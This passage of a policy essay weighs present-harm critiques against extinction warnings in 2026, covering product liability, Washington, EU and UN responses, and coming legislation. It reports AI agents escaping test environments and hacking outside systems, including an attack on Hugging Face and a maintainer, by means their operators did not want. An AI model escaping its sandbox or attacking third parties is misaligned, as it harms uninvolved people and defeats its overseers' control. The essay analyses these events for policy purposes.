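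The attack resembles a present harm because the maintainer was a real person who had not agreed to take part. It also resembles the usual account of rogue AI, because a capable system pursued a goal by means its operators did not want. The same is true of the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt in that incident and the economic damage was minimal. His forecast that similar agents could soon take over the internet is still speculative, but it is now based on an event that investigators can examine.

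Gebru's phrase "faulty, unreliable systems" describes these events quite well, because an agent that hacks a company nobody asked it to hack is a faulty product. But the agent also has to be very capable to succeed. The danger comes from both the fault and the capability, so the warnings are not overblown just because the system is faulty.

It does suggest applying existing liability law as a remedy. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* raises the same possibility for frontier laboratories. A great advantage of liability is that it doesn't require agreement about extinction. A court would ask who built the agents, who ran the test and what precautions they took. In 2023, Gebru and her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors wanted people to ask these questions about AI. If Hugging Face sued, the obvious defendant would be OpenAI.

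The British case would be harder. Anthropic made the model, but a government body was testing it with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off. The maintainer might struggle to show which of them had been careless, and would have little to claim because no damage followed. Liability generally applies after someone has suffered a loss. It may make companies more careful beforehand, but it gives them too little reason to avoid a disaster that they could never pay for or that would leave nobody to sue them. This is why Amodei and Mowshowitz want regulation as well as liability. Gebru's remedy is a good one for attacks like those of July, but it would do too little to prevent the catastrophe she doubts will happen.

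### Responses in Washington, Brussels and the UN

The executives had excellent access to officials that autumn. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed ambassadors at the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Six days later, Trump called the executives "the most brilliant people in the world" at the White House ceremony. Few critics of the industry could expect similar access. This supports the old complaint about who counts as an expert, although Hugging Face was also at the UN briefing as the victim of an attack.

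Company leaders' access to government did not produce much law. Stanton reports that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that Republicans in Congress have mostly followed him. The White House did set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei says a White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his November plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Gebru had used the same term for the industry's lobbying, but she wants courts to hold the companies to account.

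UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera. The European Commission already had a law to use and is reportedly preparing to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Such an investigation would respond to particular events, and the Commission could open it without taking a position on extinction risk.

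Measures on present harms moved in the same months, in both directions.

| When in 2026 | Advanced AI | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Last week of July | Laboratory employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | The EU postpones its high-risk duties and bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| 29 and 30 September | Executives sign voluntary standards at the White House | California's governor signs a binding law on dismissal by software |
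| 30 November to early December | Amodei publishes his plan, and the Commission reportedly prepares its investigations | The EU's ban on sexual images takes effect |

The European delay gave employers relief from rules on hiring software in the same week that the laboratories' staff raised the alarm, but the Commission had proposed it eight months earlier. The Californian law also had an earlier origin, in a bill that the governor vetoed in 2025. Neither decision is much evidence of whether the warnings of 2026 drew attention away from present harms, because officials had started work on both before the warnings.

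### What nobody can measure yet

The better test begins in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer has promised that AI will be a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that legislators would probably focus on national security and on AI that can hack banks and governments, but that there might also be hope for a national privacy law. Trump could veto either kind of bill.

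Congress considered a privacy law and failed to pass it before most of the extinction warnings, so another failure would not by itself show that those warnings had displaced the issue. Displacement would be a more plausible explanation if party leaders had a privacy bill ready, took it off the schedule to make room for a bill on frontier models, and gave that as their reason. A failure over the questions that divided legislators in 2022 would instead suggest ordinary politics. To help distinguish these cases, researchers could record which bills on present AI harms each committee intends to take up before the new members have heard much from the AI labs, which nobody did in the spring of 2023.

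The effect of a slowdown is even harder to estimate, because politicians have not agreed on what would count as one. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes support for pacing in Washington and San Francisco as a "fragile consensus" that grows and shrinks by the week. He expects governments to attempt pacing anyway, perhaps because incidents of misuse or lost control keep happening. If he is right, researchers will have trouble telling whether a legislator who votes for a waiting period in 2027 was influenced by executives such as Amodei or by incidents such as the one involving Hugging Face.
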